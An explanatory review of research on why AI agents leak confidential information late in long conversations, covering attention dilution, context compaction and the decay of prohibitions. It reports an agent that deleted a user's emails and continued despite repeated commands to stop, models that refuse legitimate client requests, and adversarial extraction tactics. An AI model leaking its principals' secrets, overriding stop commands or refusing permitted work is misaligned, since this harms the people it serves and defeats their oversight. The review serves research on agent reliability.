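# Why AI agents stop keeping information private in long cooperative conversations

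## Confidentiality instructions in conversations between agents, and what erosion means

An AI agent is a language model that a person or organisation has given a task of many steps, usually along with software tools it can use. Some of these tasks consist largely of talking to somebody else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that already do this, including a service that disputes bills by phone for its customers and a Google feature that calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability.

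To do such work, the agent often has to know things that the other side should not learn. Whoever deploys it therefore adds a confidentiality instruction, which is an instruction not to reveal given information to given recipients. The worry is that the agent will follow this instruction early in a conversation and break it later, even though the counterpart (the person or agent on the other side) means no harm. Leaks will be more common in long conversations whether the instruction's effect weakens over time or the agent just has more chances to break it, but these two problems call for different remedies.

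### What the model reads at each turn

A language model keeps nothing between one message and the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: the software that runs the agent normally sends the full conversation history with every request. Each request starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent. The two parties' alternating messages follow, along with anything the agent's tools have returned, such as a stock list or a contract. Each message is a turn, and all the text together is the context. The model produces its next message from the context, the software appends that message, the counterpart replies, and the software sends the longer context to the model. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for the company's newer models as one million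 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), far more than fifty messages of negotiation would fill.

At turn 50, the confidentiality instruction is normally still in the agent's context, word for word as it was at turn 1. If the agent leaks private information at that point, the cause must be how the model handles the instruction alongside a lot of other text.

Agents don't always see the full transcript. Anthropic offers a feature called compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a very long conversation with a summary. The system prompt is sent again with each request, but a rule that a user gave in an early message might survive only as a paraphrase. Some experiments also shorten the history on purpose. In the simulated negotiations of *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), a test of privacy among collaborating agents, each agent can look back only two rounds and otherwise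 relies on its own notes. Late in a negotiation, an agent therefore has much less text to work from than a full transcript would provide, so the results are only weak evidence about the effects of a growing context.

When two agents talk, each has its own context, including a system prompt the other cannot see. The two contexts share only the messages between the agents. An agent leaks information when it reveals something from the private part of its context in one of those messages. This differs from the older concern that language models might reproduce personal data from their training. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on that concern, and that the leakage to watch for in agents is from the model's input to its output.

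### A buyer's agent with a secret price

Suppose a company sends an agent to buy machine parts from a supplier's agent. The most the company will pay per part is a whole number of dollars from 101 to 164, and the supplier's agent starts with no reason to think any of these 64 possibilities more likely than another. The system prompt for the buyer's agent contains the maximum price and a rule against revealing it to the supplier. The supplier's agent is polite and tries to reach a deal. The two agents exchange dozens of messages about price, volumes, delivery dates and warranty terms.

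Researchers use set-ups very close to this. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer's prompt includes a reservation price, the most the buyer can pay without losing by the deal, and a rule never to reveal it in a message the counterpart can see. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), some bargaining agents know only that the other side's reservation price lies in a range where every value is equally likely, just as the supplier's agent starts with 64 equally likely values.

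An agent needs the private information to negotiate. If the supplier offers 140 dollars, the buyer's agent cannot decide whether to accept without knowing whether the buyer's limit is above or below that price. In earlier tests, an agent could leave the private fact out and lose nothing. Juneja and colleagues therefore built 200 negotiation tasks in which the private facts affect which outcomes an agent can accept, and withholding them can stall the talks or look uncooperative.

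An agent also volunteered its limit in a trial with real money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and each agent's system prompt included what its employee would pay. One agent, looking for a bicycle, opened by announcing, unprompted, that it had up to 100 dollars to spend, which was its entire budget. It still got a folding bike for 65 dollars. Anthropic describes no rule against disclosing the budget, so this was not a leak, but it shows how readily an agent can reveal its limit in ordinary friendly bargaining.

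### Full and partial leaks

A leak is a message that gives its recipient information they should not have under the instruction or the norms of the setting. The leak is full if the buyer's agent writes "our ceiling is 140". It is partial if the agent writes "we could go a little above 130", because the supplier's agent can then rule out many of the 64 values without knowing the exact one.

Studies differ on what counts as a leak. Juneja and colleagues count a verbatim disclosure as full and a potentially harmful hint as partial. With an explicit instruction in the prompt, GPT-5 fully leaked 5% of its private items and partially leaked another 20%; for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were about 10% and 40%. In *Loose Lips*, a study of dialogues between two agents, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) break each private fact into components. A message that states all of them is a full reveal, and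 one that states only some is a partial reveal. Anything a reader could only infer counts as no reveal. Li and Shi put hints such as "she seems pretty motivated" in a separate category, which they call posture. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has the widest definition, which also covers confirming or denying a fact, and even edits to a document from which the recipient could work out the fact.

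A remark that the buyer "has some room on price" would count as a partial leak for Juneja and colleagues but not as a leak for Sharma and colleagues, whose main results also cover only full reveals. Leak percentages from different studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted. Taken literally, the widest definition would even count the buyer's agent turning down an offer of 150 as a leak, since a refusal suggests a limit below that. But a rule against such signals would forbid bargaining. It seems more sensible to apply the confidentiality instruction to what the agent tells its counterpart, and not to the decisions that the buyer's limit is meant to guide.

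### When sharing is right

The phrase about the norms of the setting comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Its central claim is that privacy is different from secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that information may pass between people as long as this fits the norms of the context. To check whether it fits, one has to identify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

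*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives an example where only the recipient changes. A student on an online course is due a refund and must provide bank details to receive it. The student should share them if the member of the billing staff who handles refunds asks, but it would be wrong to share them with a fellow student who asks.

The buyer's maximum price works the same way. The agent may discuss it freely with the buyer's own finance department but must keep it from the supplier. The buyer has shared the figure under what Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, calls a principle of confidentiality, which bars the receiver from passing the information on, though here the bar covers only some recipients. Silence can therefore be a failure too. Li and Shi include test cases in which the agent's own client makes a legitimate request, such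 as asking for a summary of the client's notes. Three of the 13 models they tested failed on more than half of all cases, almost entirely because they refused too much, yet these models would score well on any measure that counts only leaks.

The theory also matters because an agent can leak either by misjudging the norm or by failing to apply a rule it was given. In the dialogues of Sharma and colleagues, the agent protecting its user's privacy holds an average of 147 personal facts about that user. Its prompt contains at most a general principle about appropriate sharing, with no list of what to withhold, so the agent has to work out for itself that a landlord should not hear about a diagnosis. An agent that misjudges this is as likely to do so in its first message as in its fortieth, which means such a leak is not erosion. The buyer's agent has an easier job here because its prompt names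 both the secret and the party to keep it from.

### Leaks without an attacker

Mireshghallah's example of a leak that nobody sought comes from an OpenAI livestream. The presenters gave ChatGPT a list of people and their planned Secret Santa gifts, and asked it to write an email to the group. The email revealed all the gifts to everyone while reminding them to keep the gifts a surprise. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer applications, identifies the same fault, which is that the agent's output includes more than the task calls for.

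The negotiations of Juneja and colleagues are cooperative in this sense, as are the dialogues of Sharma and colleagues and the scenarios that Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote for *PAC-BENCH*, where two agents with different owners share a goal and each has an explicit list of things it may not disclose. Two sides can cooperate without wanting the same thing. The supplier's agent would like a higher price. It does not try to find out the buyer's limit, but if it learns the limit it will probably use it, as Juneja and colleagues point out about negotiating partners in general.

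Deliberate extraction is a different problem from erosion. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the recipient is an adversary who wants information it has no right to and adapts its requests to the agent's replies. Li and Shi's counterparties probe, flatter and invent deadlines. Ebead and colleagues give the asker the goal of obtaining the private item in every scenario where sharing it would be wrong. Leak rates from such tests measure how well a model resists pressure, and may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a pleasant conversation where no one pushes.

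Innocent requests for private information are hard to classify. Suppose the supplier's agent writes, "What budget are you working with? I can suggest a configuration that fits." An attacker could send the same message, so the wording doesn't show whether the counterpart is cooperative. Its response to a refusal is better evidence. A cooperative counterpart accepts "I can't share that" and suggests two or three configurations at different prices, while an adversary rephrases the question and tries again. A single question with a reason in the task counts as cooperative, and it is probably the hardest request for the agent to handle in a cooperative conversation, because a direct answer would help with the task.

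### More leaks, or a weaker rule

Let $h_t$ be the per-turn leak rate: the probability that the buyer's agent leaks at its turn $t$, given that it has not leaked before. Only the agent's own turns count here, since the supplier's agent has no secret price to give away. To reach turn $T$ with a clean record the agent has to get through turn 1, then turn 2, and so on, so the probabilities of not leaking multiply. The cumulative leak rate, the probability of at least one leak by turn $T$, is what remains:

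$$L_T = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

This does not assume that turns are independent, because $h_t$ is already conditional on there being no earlier failure. Statisticians call $h_t$ a hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses it for a task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent can claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The paper uses the hazard because a final success rate does not show whether failures came early or late, and the same reason applies here. The estimate of $h_t$ is the number of conversations that first fail at turn $t$ divided by the number that had not failed before it. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) builds its survival curves for safety failures in ten-turn dialogues from these same fractions.

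This example compares three invented agents over 50 turns. The first has a constant 1% chance of leaking at each turn. The second starts at 0.04%, and its chance rises by 0.04 percentage points each turn, reaching 2% at turn 50. The third has a 20% chance at each of its first two turns and a 0.1% chance at every turn after that.

| Cumulative leak rate by | Constant rate | Rising rate | Early leaks |
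|---|---|---|---|
| turn 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 36% |
| turn 5 | 5% | 0.6% | 36% |
| turn 25 | 22% | 12% | 37% |
| turn 50 | 39% | 40% | 39% |

By turn 50 the three are nearly equal, so an experiment that ran only 50-turn conversations and counted those with leaks could not tell them apart. Adding a five-turn condition and finding fewer leaks there would not prove erosion either, because the total in every column must rise with each turn that has any chance of a leak.

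The three patterns differ in how many of the conversations still clean after turn 25 leak in the next 25 turns. With the constant rate, 22% leak, the same as in the first half. With the rising rate, 32% leak, up from 12%. With early leaks, about 2.5% do. Only the rising rate is erosion in the strict sense, because it is the only case in which the instruction protects the price less well at turn 50 than at turn 1. The agent with the constant rate follows its rule as well as it ever did but has more occasions to slip. The agent with early leaks mishandled the secret at the outset, and a reminder at turn 25 would come too late to do much good. Park and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both found this last pattern, with leaks concentrated in the first few exchanges.

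Averaging over many conversations, though, can make the leak rate appear to fall when it is constant within each one. Suppose the agent leaks its secret at a rate of 10% per turn in half the conversations and 0.1% in the other half. At turn 1 the average rate is about 5%. By turn 50 nearly all the conversations with the higher rate have leaked and dropped out of the count, so the average among the remainder is under 0.2%, even though the rule has not become stronger in any of them. A falling average is therefore weak evidence that an instruction stays effective, and it could hide a modest rise within individual conversations. This effect cannot produce a rising average, because losing the leakiest conversations pulls the average down.

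Even a rising rate may have little to do with the age of the instruction, because talk of money often comes late. If the supplier's agent spends thirty messages on specifications and then asks about the budget, $h_t$ will jump at the buyer's next turn, but it would have jumped at turn 3 if the question had come then. A fair test would ask the agent the same question at turn 5 in some conversations and at turn 45 in others, with everything else kept as similar as possible.

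## How an early instruction loses influence as the conversation grows

The buyer's confidentiality instruction may protect the price less well at turn 50 than at turn 1, even though its wording is the same. The usual explanation is attention dilution. Attention is the operation through which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. The total amount of attention is fixed and each new message takes up some of it, so the instruction's share can shrink as the conversation grows.

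### How attention works

A language model writes one token at a time. It represents each token in the context as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that carries information from one token to another.

Suppose the buyer's agent has written "The most we can pay is" and has to produce the next token. The model computes a query from the vector of the latest token, and a key and a value from the vector of every token so far. It multiplies the query and each key together number by number and adds up the products, which gives every token a score. The better a token's key fits the query, the higher its score. The model then converts the scores into weights:

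$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, $a_j$ is its attention weight, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the context. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the vector of the latest token.

Each layer has many attention heads, which do all this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. One head might give most weight to the preceding word, while another might link a question about money to earlier text about money. After the last layer, the model converts the latest vector into a probability for every possible next token. The confidentiality instruction has worked if "140" gets a very low probability.

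### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the instruction takes up $k$ of the $n$ tokens in the context. If every token had the same score, the instruction would get a share $k/n$ of the attention. Now let each instruction token score higher than the other tokens by an amount $d$. Each one then counts for $e^d$ ordinary tokens, and the instruction's share is

$$S = \frac{k e^{d}}{k e^{d} + n - k}$$

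Early in the negotiation, a 500-token instruction might make up a fifth of a 2,500-token context. After dozens of messages and a draft contract, the context might be 50,000 tokens long, and the same instruction would make up 1% of it.

| Score advantage $d$ | One instruction token counts for | Share at 2,500 tokens | Share at 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ordinary token | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
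| 3.2 | 25 | 86% | 20% |
| 5.2 | 181 | 98% | 65% |

With any fixed advantage, the share falls as the context grows. Solving for $d$ shows what it would take to keep the share constant:

$$d = \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \ln\frac{n-k}{k}$$

The first term is constant if $S$ is, while the second grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The second term rises by 3.2 as $n$ grows from 2,500 to 50,000 tokens. To keep its share over that range, an instruction that starts with 20% needs its advantage to rise from 0 to 3.2, and one that starts with 65% needs a rise from 2 to 5.2.

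A model cannot raise the advantage without limit. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) points out that most current transformers, the type of network behind these models, rescale their vectors before computing scores, which limits how large a score can get. Beyond some length, a fixed prompt's share of attention must therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

But that length may be far longer than any real conversation. In one small trained model, Xiang found that the highest and lowest scores for a typical token were 17 to 18 apart in the early layers. With an advantage of 17, each instruction token would carry as much weight as about 24 million ordinary ones, so a context of 50,000 tokens would barely reduce its share. Dilution at practical lengths is therefore mathematically possible but not inevitable.

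The advantage also depends on what the model is writing. During thirty messages about thread sizes, the attention heads may give little weight to a rule about prices. When the supplier's agent then asks about the budget, the new queries might match the rule very well, and its share of attention could jump back up when the rule is needed.

### The first measurements in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for the effect in conversations where nobody was attacking the model. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, or sixteen turns. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a fixed question and had a small program score the reply. They used the same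 question in early and late rounds so that the comparison would be fair.

In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters followed its system prompt less closely as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence to its own prompt still fell by about 10%. Both models are now old. The 100 system prompts in the test covered things like language, format, character and memorised facts, and none gave the model a secret to keep from its partner.

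Li and colleagues then measured the total attention weight that one head in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt across 12 conversations. The total stayed almost level while the agent wrote a message but dropped sharply between messages. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the total would have declined smoothly. Their explanation is that the vectors for the agent's own words point in much the same directions as those for the prompt, while the partner's words add new directions. They prove a version of this for a simplified network, but they claim only that drift and falling attention occurred together.

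The proposed correction, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down all the other weights. With a power of one half, a share of 20% becomes 45% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the share grows by a larger factor the more it has been diluted. The chatbot followed its instructions better with the correction, but its score on a general knowledge test fell as the correction got stronger. Split-softmax helped most in the early rounds, whereas repeating the system prompt helped more in the later ones. The improvement is only weak evidence that dilution caused the chatbot's lapses, because extra attention might make a model follow an instruction better whatever the cause.

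### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang measured the prompt's effect on the model's vectors directly. He gave a model two prompts that differed slightly, for instance in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris, and followed both with the same human-written text. Because the later text was identical, any difference between its vectors in the two cases must have come from the prompts. The difference shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. An $\alpha$ of 1 would match the $1/t$ decline in a prompt's share of attention when attention is uniform.

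In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With an exponent of 0.6, making the text ten times as long leaves a quarter of the difference, while an exponent of 1 would leave a tenth. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference from changing one word. A more distinctive instruction might therefore start with more influence but lose it just as fast.

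Xiang tested whether dilution causes the fading by cancelling the dilution. The intervention adds an amount to each prompt token's score that grows with the logarithm of the context length, as the formula for $d$ requires. In the last layer of a 160-million-parameter model, this cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same boost to a stretch of later text, as a placebo, cut it only to 0.53. A version tuned to each head stopped the fading altogether but raised the model's perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that the fading in these networks depends on dilution. The intervention is much better evidence than finding that two declines coincide, but it was tested on very small models and is about vectors rather than behaviour.

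The boost improved behaviour only modestly in real conversations. Xiang told a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model to answer only in French, then asked it in English, eight times, for the next chapter of a story. Without any boost, 25 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. The logarithmic boost, tried at two strengths, raised this to 27 and 29, and constant boosts of the same average size raised it to 27 and 28. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Since constant boosts did about as well, the benefit seems to come from extra attention in general, and increasing the boost as the context grows seems to add little.

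The boost also made the model talk about the instruction itself more often. When the model had to write a single answer of fixed length, the share of answers that talked about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of that text was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-request conversations, the extra mentions were mostly in the first reply. Even that could be a problem for the buyer's agent, because the boosted system prompt would also contain the maximum price, which the agent might repeat.

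### From attention to behaviour

A low attention share does not show that the model is ignoring an instruction. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token or on punctuation, which carry no specific information about the prompt. Information from the prompt can also reach a token indirectly, through the tokens in between. Xiang attributed about half of the prompt's remaining effect in the deeper layers of one trained model to this route, which the attention weights on the prompt don't measure. Xiang therefore calls attention weights a misleading proxy for influence, which is a reason for caution about the single head that Li and colleagues plotted.

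No one knows how much attention a rule needs, either. A 1% share may be enough for "never reveal the maximum price" if the relevant attention heads pick up the rule when the price is discussed. If the price and the rule sit next to each other in the system prompt and both lose attention at the same rate, the model becomes less likely to suppress the price but perhaps also less likely to mention it. Dilution would make leaks more likely mainly if something kept the price prominent. Bargaining does that, because the agent has to consult its limit whenever an offer arrives.

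None of these experiments measured attention and leaks in the same conversations. Tests of behaviour are needed to show whether old instructions lose influence in practice, and recent ones have given conflicting results.

### Ordinary instructions over many exchanges

The longest of these tests shows a clear decline. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 50 exchanges, each a user's message and a reply. The users' instructions came from real chats and included "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". Another model judged each reply separately. When the user gave one instruction at the start and never changed it, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first exchange and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall, and its accuracy fell by at most 12%.

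In another condition, the user replaced the old instruction with a new one every ten exchanges. At exchange 41, despite the long context, the models followed the new instruction about as well as they had followed the first one at the start. Something about being recent must therefore help. If only the number of tokens mattered, as the simplest account of dilution holds, a new instruction in a long context would get the same small share of attention as an old one, and the models would follow it just as badly. The attention heads may give higher scores to nearby text, or a new instruction may benefit from having no earlier replies that break it. Still, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first exchange, which fits the idea that a longer context makes instructions harder to keep following.

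A simpler explanation for part of the 26% drop could be that some models no longer had the original instruction. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, the test removed the oldest messages, which could include that instruction. Canaverde and colleagues also tested a condition in which every instruction still in force had appeared within the last 15 exchanges, so none would have been removed. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, but part of that drop could have come from instructions accumulating, since following several at once is harder than following one.

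Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that in shorter conversations, models struggled mainly because they had to follow several instructions at once. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations with four to ten user messages, and scored only the final reply. Models followed an instruction from the opening message as often as one stated just before the end, and the total length of the conversation made no detectable difference. However, models passed 33% of tasks with one instruction, 21% with two and 13% with three.

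These results are compatible if the decline takes more than ten exchanges to appear, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret the difference. The results may also differ because Xu and colleagues gave every model the same earlier replies, written in advance by a strong model, whereas in SEQUOR each model continued from its own replies, including any that had already broken the rule. Many of the instructions in COMPLEXIF are also hard to follow at any point, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. On average, models satisfied only 37.5% of these format rules, which left less room for their performance to fall as the conversation grew.

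Both tests are only indirect evidence about confidentiality. Canaverde and colleagues tested rules about the form, style and structure of a reply and left out rules about its content, such as a rule about keeping secrets. Many of their rules also apply to every reply, while the buyer's rule may not apply for forty turns. The buyer's rule is also a prohibition, and prohibitions may lose influence differently from requirements.

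### Failures without forgetting

A model can also fail to follow an instruction that it can still recite. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models as they developed research proposals over six user messages. Each model began from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. The user then asked for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component". After each of the first five replies, the experimenter asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate.

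Kruthof found that a model's final proposal could stretch or violate a constraint that the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this happened in 8% of the conversations with a correct restatement for GPT-5.4 and in 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these failures were stretches rather than outright violations. GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, gave higher rates for every model.

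The largest context filled only 6.3% of the available window, so the model could always read the brief. It also restated the brief when asked, so it had not forgotten it in the ordinary sense. The brief could still have been diluted, because dilution depends on how much other text there is, not on how much room is left. In a 128,000-token window, 6.3% would be about 8,000 tokens, and a 500-token brief would make up about 6% of that. As Kruthof notes, restating a brief on request shows only that the model can find it, not how much the brief influences the model while it writes something else.

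Other results from the study count against dilution as the main cause. When the user only wrote "Continue." for the same number of turns, the models kept to their constraints better, by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and the length of the final proposals did not explain the gap. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of two models scored turn by turn, nearly all of the decline came with the first request for improvement, before much text had built up. The user's requests evidently mattered more than the length of the conversation. The buyer's agent could be in a similar position if the supplier's agent keeps asking, reasonably, for more detail to improve its offer.

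### Rules that a summary deletes

Compaction can remove the instruction from the context altogether, whereas in the earlier cases it remained there but was outweighed by other text or a newer request. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, the model can no longer access anything the summary omits. Developers use compaction partly because models perform worse in long contexts. By the arithmetic above, compaction should also strengthen an instruction that the summary keeps. Under uniform attention, cutting a context from 50,000 tokens to 2,500 would raise a 500-token instruction's share of attention from 1% back to 20%.

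*Governance Decay* (2026) separates the effect of deleting an instruction from the effect of diluting it. With an organisation's policy in the full context, none of the tested models violated it. After a single compaction, the violation rate averaged 30%, ranging from 0% to 59% between models. For one model, a GLM, the researchers changed only whether the policy was present. The model never violated the policy in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the policy, it violated it 60% of the time. When the researchers put the policy back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The experiment clearly shows the effect of deletion, but the text was too short to reveal much about dilution over 50,000 tokens.

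Violations of organisation-specific policies rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 for safety norms that models learn in training. A rule against revealing a buyer's maximum price to a supplier is an organisation-specific policy. Once the text is gone, a model can't recover the rule from its training, although it might still guess that the price is sensitive.

Repeated summarization, or compaction, loses more of the early instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules against cheating in a programming task, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. When the researchers forced compaction at different lengths, models with large context windows did about as well on the tasks as before, so a developer who looked only at task success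 could easily overlook the missing rules. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions of the form "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build.

Summarizing a negotiation could introduce the same bias. The summary would probably keep the maximum price, which is essential to the task, but might leave out the rule against revealing it, which is only a side condition. The agent's context would then contain the price with no indication that it was private.

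In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a loss of this kind outside the laboratory. Yue had asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting messages and continued despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Yue's own explanation, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, was that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Yue had also tried to remove standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said that one might have remained, as reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

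Yue had given the instruction in a message, which a summary can replace, and not in the system prompt. Similarly, if a buyer tells the agent at turn 12 to keep a second fact from the supplier, such as that the current stock of parts runs out in March, the summary has to include that rule too. After a leak, the developer should first check the exact context the model received when it wrote the leaking message, because if the rule was missing, dilution did not cause the leak.

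## Why prohibitions may fade sooner than requirements

The buyer's confidentiality instruction is a prohibition, since it tells the agent what not to write. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that as a conversation grows, agents stop following prohibitions first, while they keep following requirements, such as including an order number in every message. If that is right, a developer could see an agent meet every requirement for fifty messages and not notice that the rule protecting the price had stopped working.

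### Defaults and examples

One reason prohibitions may fade sooner than requirements is that they often have to stop the model from doing what it would otherwise do. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how hard that is using 2,500 prompts with obvious one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, Rana computed how likely a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was to give the obvious word, then told the model not to use it and sampled 16 answers. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was under 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

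Among the prompts with the strongest pull, the words "Do not" got about 0.6% of the attention whether the model obeyed or not, so these failures don't seem to come from a lack of attention to the rule. When the model failed, its last six layers suppressed the forbidden word much less. For the buyer's agent, the pull is probably strongest when the supplier asks about the budget, because the maximum price is the natural answer. But Rana's prompts were single messages, so they can't show that a prohibition weakens over time. Gamage attributes the weakening to attention dilution, in which the model has to override its default in every reply, using a rule that gets less and less of its attention.

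The other reason is that the model imitates its earlier replies. If a rule requires every reply to begin with "STATUS:", the transcript soon contains many examples that the model can copy without referring to the rule. If a rule forbids bullet points, a reply that follows it contains no sign that anything was left out. But once the model breaks the rule, the transcript contains a bulleted list to copy, and imitation works against the rule.

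Models seem to copy themselves more as a conversation grows. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents gave a growing share of attention to their own earlier replies, while the share for the user's messages stayed about the same. Periodically deleting old exchanges raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54 to 69, although the shorter context may also have helped. Copying can spread mistakes too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier results suggesting that reasoning before each answer may solve it.

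### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

Gamage tested the claim in 4,416 trials with 12 models and no attacker. In each trial, a user asked the model to investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements and five prohibitions. The user then asked for specific checks and, after turn 5, only told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user requested a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked that reply against all eight rules. Gamage counts a full exchange as one turn, so turn 25 comes about fifty messages into the conversation.

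The trials had three arms. One added nothing to the conversation. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third, run on only two models, padded the conversation with a similar amount of text describing neutral monitoring tools. Most combinations of model, arm and depth had 30 trials.

Mistral Large 3 showed this difference most clearly. With no added material, it obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the required incident number in every trial. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules under the same condition, and used bullet points in only two of 185 trials with the tool descriptions added.

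The table gives compliance at turns 5 and 25, with no added material, for the other three models that have results for each rule.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: end with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Required: include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
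| Forbidden: bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| Forbidden: headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Forbidden: code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| Forbidden: first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Forbidden: the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage summarizes the decline with the safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule drops below 50%. The estimate assumes that compliance changes linearly between the tested depths. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which gives a safe turn depth of 10.6 (95% interval 5.0 to 16.7). Qwen's safe turn depth is 7.1. Gamage suggests restating the rules before that turn.

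The measure has problems. It is defined using the arm with tool descriptions, but Qwen's compliance there had fallen to 10% by turn 5, so the figure of 7.1 must come from the arm without them. Nemotron is listed as safe beyond turn 25, although its compliance in the arm with tool descriptions was below 50% at every depth. A 50% threshold is also far too low for keeping a secret. Mistral broke the rule in 27% of trials at turn 5, which was still within its "safe" depth.

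### Does the claim hold for every rule?

The table gives little support to a general claim about prohibitions. Bullet points account for most of the violations. Compliance with the other four prohibitions was still at least 87% at turn 25, except for code blocks in Mistral. Qwen usually failed to add the closing tag, one of the easiest requirements. Gamage suggests that the tag leaves no visible trace for the model to copy, but every reply that obeys the rule ends with the tag.

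In the paper's figures, averaged over all depths and the two main arms, prohibitions failed more often than requirements in Mistral (17% of the time against 2%) but less often in Nemotron (11% against 17%) and Qwen (17% against 23%). The paper nonetheless reports that prohibitions failed significantly more often in all three models. Its chi-squared statistic measures the size of a difference but not its direction.

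The results for the other eight models are inconclusive because Gamage recorded only whether the model broke at least one rule in each trial. GPT-4o-mini did so in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so this measure could not show a decline.

A score near 100% on a prohibition may not mean much either, since the model might have avoided the forbidden thing without being told to. *StateWise* (2026) measured how often a model's replies satisfied various rules it had not been given. The replies avoided the forbidden word 94% to 95% of the time, but satisfied nearly every other type of rule less than 5% of the time. Gamage ran no trials without the policy, so it is unclear how much the rule against "however" reduced the word's use.

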